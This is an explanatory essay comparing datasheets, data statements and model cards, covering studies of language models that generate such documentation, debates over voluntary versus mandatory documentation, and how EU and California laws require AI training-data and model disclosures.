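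The team used the results to clarify the schema, add missing elements and collect practical advice. They then compared it closely with datasheets and filled the gaps. This work produced Version 2, with a guide for writers that came out in 2021, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024). Nearly all the workshop participants worked in language technology, and they took part as dataset creators. The workshop therefore tested whether specialists could write data statements, but it gave no evidence on whether someone like the hospital's IT staff could use one.

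McMillan-Major and Bender released Version 3 of the data statements guide in 2024. In her announcement, Bender wrote that it built on McMillan-Major's dissertation, which drew lessons from Deaf and Indigenous communities. She added that it would also help people plan data collection. This brings data statements closer to datasheets, which include many questions that dataset creators should read before collecting any data.

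### The three documents compared

| | Datasheet | Data statement | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any dataset | A dataset of speech or writing | A trained model |
| Main readers | Creators of datasets and people choosing one | Developers and users of language technology | People choosing, using or affected by a model |
| Inspiration | Datasheets for electronic components | Descriptions of participants in medical and social research | TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline |
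| Distinctive content | Consent, pay, licensing and maintenance | Language variety, and the backgrounds of speakers and annotators | Error rates for different groups |

The row on inspiration follows McMillan-Major and colleagues. The data statement for the hate speech tweets records that most of the expert annotators were Danish. A datasheet would not have to include this, because its questions cover what kind of workers took part and what they earned, but not their native language. It would, however, record whether the people who wrote the tweets had consented and who would correct labelling errors, and the data statement schema has no part for either. Gebru and colleagues suggest that people documenting language data could add Bender and Friedman's questions to a datasheet.

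Neither document can show how well a particular model works. Someone who read that the racist tweets were mostly about Islam might suspect that a model trained on them would miss other racism, but a developer would have to test the model to confirm it, and the result would belong in a model card. The card alone might not explain the result, because a high error rate for one group could come from the training examples, the labels or the test itself. A reader would need to know about the data to tell which was likely.

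### Whether software should write the documentation

Filling in these documents takes time, so Gebru and colleagues' 2018 draft proposed an interactive survey that would automatically turn a creator's answers into a datasheet. By January 2020 they had added that the process of creating a datasheet was not meant to be automated, and the final version keeps this position. They wanted creators to answer the questions by hand so that they would think about what they were doing and perhaps change it. Both positions still relied on a person to answer every question, which language models can now do instead.

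*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models write model cards and data cards, a later format similar to datasheets. Ten models wrote the cards using only the research paper about each model or dataset, and three language models graded a sample of 500 on a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring model averaged 4.55 on model cards, with 79% of the expected fields filled in, and 4.30 on data cards, with 70% filled in. All ten scored lower on data cards. On average, the ten models covered more than 70% of the expected fields on model details and performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance.

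Zhang and colleagues say the data cards were weaker because papers often treat datasets as a side matter. When they also gave the best model the code repository and the Hugging Face page, its cards barely improved, so missing sources are not the whole problem. The grades are limited too, because language models also generated the reference cards. Two human reviewers rated samples of these at about 4.4 and 3.7 out of 5. The ten models tested were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

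Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used a language model to write cards for 48 popular Hugging Face models from their papers and technical files. A panel of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the cards (54%). The other 22 averaged 1.4 faulty sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with a cited source, such as the wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. The generated text resembled the original cards least in sections that require interpretation, such as recommendations and the reasons for choosing the data. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Toma and colleagues chose models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words. They also found that the research paper was the most useful source, and many models without a card have no paper.

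Their study also shows that using a language model to write better cards cannot make up for tests that nobody ran. The section for intersectional results was empty in 44 of the 48 original cards and still empty in 41 of the generated ones.

Both studies measured the finished text, while Gebru and colleagues' objection concerns what creators learn by writing it. Research cited by McMillan-Major and colleagues gives the objection some support, suggesting that datasheets can make developers more aware of ethical issues. The objection is weaker for old datasets, whose creators can no longer change how they gathered the data, so a generated draft that a person has checked is probably better than nothing. The drawback is greater for a new dataset, because a team that expects software to write its datasheet afterwards has little reason to read the question about consent while it can still ask people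 for it.

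## Voluntary norm or legal duty: what the authors argued

A template's effect depends on who expects developers to fill it in. Under a voluntary norm, developers write documentation because their profession expects it, and they face no formal penalty if they don't. An institutional requirement is a condition that a journal, funder, employer or certification body sets for anyone who deals with it. For example, a conference might reject any paper that lacks a data statement. A legal mandate is a duty in a statute or regulation, which the state can enforce.

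In 2018, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked for a voluntary norm, while Bender and Friedman wanted institutions to eventually require data statements. The first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" predicted that AI would need laws, but a later version omitted this. None of the three papers proposed a law requiring its form of documentation, though several of their authors have since called for legislation.

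### What the 2018 papers asked for

Mitchell and colleagues "recommend" that developers publish model cards and hope to "encourage" them to do so. They name no body to check the cards and no penalty for omitting one. They describe a commercial incentive, since customers would use the cards to choose a model. This gives a company with good results a reason to publish, but a company whose model works badly for some group has a reason not to, at least until cards are so common that customers notice a missing one.

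Mitchell and colleagues doubted that standardization would soon prevent misleading cards, so they wanted developers to combine cards with other checks, including third-party audits, attempts by technical and non-technical people to make the model fail, and better ways for users to report problems. They did not discuss who would make a company give an auditor access. But they did not oppose legal rules, and wrote that cards would suit requirements others had recently proposed for algorithms used in government benefits, employment and criminal justice.

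In their 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues were more willing to predict government regulation. They compared AI with the early car industry, which developed before driving licences and safety standards, and expected AI to need "both laws and regulations", especially for high-stakes uses. This forecast was about AI in general; for datasheets, they relied on the profession to agree on a format and on organisations to see the benefits. A small organisation could use datasheets to show that it was more transparent than its larger rivals, although the paperwork might also burden it more. Besides the legal risk, they acknowledged that a detailed datasheet could bring bad publicity or help a competitor.

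The January 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" no longer included the comparison with cars, the prediction about laws, or a discussion of product liability and market forces. It describes the datasheet questions as not "complete or prescriptive" and expects organisations to adapt them. This flexibility was not new, since the draft had already called its questions not "definitive". Removing the prediction also does not show that the authors had abandoned it. The revised version still discusses the legal safeguards for people in drug trials, and describes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as the closest equivalent for machine learning. But someone who read only that version could reasonably take datasheets for a purely voluntary proposal.

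Bender and Friedman went furthest in calling for mandatory documentation. In their section on policy, they write that including the long form of a data statement in system documentation "should be a requirement" for academia, industry and government, although they introduce data statements as a "professional practice", which sounds like a voluntary norm. They want journals and conferences to require the short form, and certification bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to require the long form where appropriate. They also suggest that funders could ask for data statements in applicants' data management plans. They advise even organisations that never share their data, such as the US National Security Agency, to write data statements for internal use.

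Bender and Friedman made these recommendations conditional on data statements turning out to be as useful as they hoped, and they wanted researchers to use data statements widely before anyone standardized them. Journals can reject papers and certifiers can withhold certificates, but neither can enforce the recommendations against a company that doesn't seek publication or certification. For such cases, Bender and Friedman mainly suggested that people avoid systems that come without the information a data statement provides.

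Bender and Friedman came closest to proposing a law when they discussed algorithmic impact statements, which other groups had modelled on the environmental impact statements that precede large building projects. Those groups wanted organisations to describe the data behind an automated system but had not specified how, so Bender and Friedman offered data statements as a method. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they were supplying a document that a law written by others might use.

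### A publication rule that goes wrong

Bender and Friedman also imagined how a requirement could do harm. In their scenario, data statements become so popular that in 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language technology, proposes requiring them in research papers. A committee consults the profession, and in 2028 the association adopts a standard with fixed fields and strict instructions so that software can analyse many statements at once.

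Researchers do find it easier to compare and combine datasets. But the number of papers from under-represented regions soon drops sharply, and fewer researchers anywhere publish new datasets. The association surveys its members and finds two causes. Its conferences have been rejecting papers without review because their data statements were missing or inadequate, and many of these papers came from institutions that had rarely taken part in the conferences before. Researchers who might have created new datasets have also been reusing old ones, because they can copy the existing data statements. The association sets up a mentoring service and considers relaxing the standard.

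Bender and Friedman call the scenario plausible but do not predict it. They recommend gaining experience and having mentors ready before setting a standard. Mentors could help newcomers whose papers would otherwise be rejected, but they would do less about the copying, which is arguably the worse problem for the proposal. Data statements are supposed to show whose language is missing from existing datasets, and a rule that discourages new datasets would leave those gaps unfilled.

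The real association has adopted a milder rule. Authors who submit papers through ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing system, must complete a Responsible NLP Research checklist. One question is whether they documented the languages, subject areas and demographic groups in their data. Authors can answer "no" and explain why. A data statement is one way to answer the question, but they do not have to use Bender and Friedman's schema.

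### Electronics, medicine and cars

All three groups pointed to other fields that already document their products or research. But different bodies enforce the rules in those fields, so the comparisons support different conclusions.

| Field | Practice | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | Manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component | Buyers, with the help of industry standards |
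| Medical research | Researchers follow a checklist when reporting a trial | Journals |
| Drug approval | Companies break down trial results by age, race and gender | A government regulator |
| Car safety | Testers use crash dummies with typical female proportions | Regulators and insurers |

Electronics offers the best case for a voluntary norm. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for components, reports that nearly 20,000 experts take part in its work. In their 2018 draft, Gebru and colleagues wrote that a hardware builder would "never buy a component that does not have a datasheet". Engineers have good reason to be strict, because a faulty capacitor can ruin their own product. But when a hiring model wrongly rejects applicants, much of the harm falls on them rather than on the company that bought it. Gebru and colleagues also noted that AI practitioners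 were already training models on data whose limits they did not understand, so the market had not produced the same demand for documentation. They thought that differences in product liability could also make datasheets harder to establish in AI.

Bender and Friedman's medical example supports having institutions require documentation. Journal editors and specialists in clinical trials began developing the CONSORT guidelines in 1993, and 70 medical journals had endorsed them by the time Bender and Friedman wrote. The guidelines include a checklist on which researchers show where their paper covers each item, such as who was eligible for the trial. This works because researchers need to publish, whereas most companies that sell AI systems do not.

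Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1998 mandate from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender. They use it only to argue that developers should report results by group, and draw no conclusion about who should make them do it. The example nonetheless suggests a case for a legal duty. Patients cannot test a drug for themselves, just as job applicants cannot test a hiring model, so a regulator demands the evidence on their behalf. This is closer to the harms that worried Mitchell and colleagues than the electronics comparison is.

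A mandate alone may not be enough, however. In their 2020 version, Gebru and colleagues describe a 2014 FDA plan to make results for subpopulations available. The FDA was still working on this 16 years after its mandate, which suggests that the rule alone had not given doctors and patients the figures.

The example of car safety supports both kinds of compulsory rule. Mitchell and colleagues write that testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They cite the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Gebru and colleagues also make a comparison with cars, drawing on documents from the federal safety regulator.

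### Later calls for regulation

Gebru had become much more sceptical of voluntary documentation by 2022, after Google had fired her and she had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She told The Markup that a company would not hire five people instead of one to produce a model card and a datasheet, or spend three years on a product it could release in a month. Managers also had a reason to discourage staff from looking for bias, she argued, because they would have to fix whatever was found. "That is why we need regulation," she said. She wanted a law requiring companies to prove they had carried out impact assessments.

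The 2018 datasheets draft had been more optimistic about the work involved, estimating that documenting a dataset took far less work than preparing it for release. Gebru's larger figure of five people and three years was probably illustrative, and it may include the testing and repairs that honest documentation would require. She made a similar point to the *Guardian* a year later, saying that companies would not regulate themselves without "external pressure" (quoted in Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*).

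In March 2023, authors from all three 2018 projects jointly called for a legal duty to document AI systems. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who later co-wrote the revised data statement schema, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. The Future of Life Institute cited that paper in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The four replied on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that regulation should focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices", and that the law should make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures. The statement commits only those four people, since Friedman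 and most of the model cards and datasheets authors did not sign it.

The CLeAR Documentation Framework, which Harvard's Shorenstein Center published in May 2024, says documentation "should be mandatory". It also says documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, the four qualities that give the framework its name. Its authors include Mitchell, McMillan-Major, datasheets co-author Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, and people who had worked on the Dataset Nutrition Label and IBM's FactSheets, but not Gebru, Bender or Friedman.

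Mitchell gave the most detailed proposal in her Senate testimony that September, after warning that she was not a regulator and did not know the whole regulatory landscape. For large deployed systems, she wanted the law to require documents showing that the developer had analysed possible harms before building the system. Companies covered by the law would also have to document development in a form that outsiders could audit. She recommended datasheets, data statements or similar documents for the data, and model cards and system cards for the finished product.

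Mitchell suggested that the law might dictate what companies must show instead of what they must do. For example, a company might have to show that its system performs fairly across protected groups, but could choose how to achieve this. She described testing for fair treatment as fundamental to model cards. She also asked legislators not to write "accuracy" into law as the required measure. For a system that detects cancer, the share of real cancers it finds may matter more.

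She also addressed companies that invoke trade secrets. Transparency, she argued, can mean publishing all the training data, but it can also mean showing details to a few trusted people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. She advised regulators not to let companies turn a discussion of the second option into an argument about the first. In the 2018 paper, Mitchell and her co-authors had allowed a company to leave proprietary details out of its card. Under her 2024 proposal, the company could still keep them from the public but would have to show them to an accredited outside auditor. This would close a large gap in the original template, but it would not help the job applicants and defendants whom the paper had listed among a card's readers, because they would have to trust the auditor.

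### Whether disclosure rules work

Even a legal duty to document may achieve little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which discusses California's training data law and the EU's AI Act, describes three gaps in such rules. The required information may not serve the law's stated purpose, the state may not check whether companies comply, and even accurate disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

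The 2018 papers are strongest on the first of these, since they list in detail what to disclose and explain why each item matters. But writing such a list into law carries a risk. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* presents advice from experts who wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. They warned that endorsing narrow evaluation methods could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise" and noted that standardized documentation was still an active area of research. Bender and Friedman had similarly recommended years of use before a fixed standard.

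"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests outside audits, but the early papers otherwise offer little on enforcement. Many published cards have no evaluation section, which shows the limits of relying on goodwill. Mitchell's testimony is more specific. She compares the inspections she has in mind to financial audits and asks for stronger protection for employees who report wrongdoing. As she understands it, existing protections are almost meaningless because a company can easily punish a whistleblower and claim another reason.

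Turning disclosure into results is the hardest step. Bender and Friedman called data statements "enabling infrastructure" and never claimed they would solve bias. They borrowed an example about office technology that Friedman had used in 1997. Designers who make technology that disabled people cannot use shut them out of jobs, but even when the technology is accessible, disabled people still depend on employers to hire them. Documentation likewise lets people notice that a system is unsuitable, but somebody still has to act on it.

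Mitchell's answer is to require companies to demonstrate that a system is fair before they deploy it, which she argued would make them keep improving it until they can. That might well work, but it goes beyond a documentation rule, because a regulator would have to decide what counts as fair. As with the smile detector, standards such as equality of odds and predictive parity can conflict, so a legislator who requires "fair performance" has to choose between them or let the company choose the one on which it does best. Under Gebru's proposal, somebody would similarly have to judge whether a company's impact assessment was good enough.

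### Current law

EU and California laws now require documents that overlap with all three proposals, mostly without prescribing a format. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act lists what the technical documentation must cover, but only the public summary has to follow an official template. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, come closest to a model card because they require accuracy figures for specific groups of people, but these rules do not yet apply. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data that covers points such as its sources, any personal information in it and how they cleaned it. The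 summary resembles a short datasheet but has no set template. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions, which they may include in a model card or system card. Neither California law requires error rates for different groups of people.
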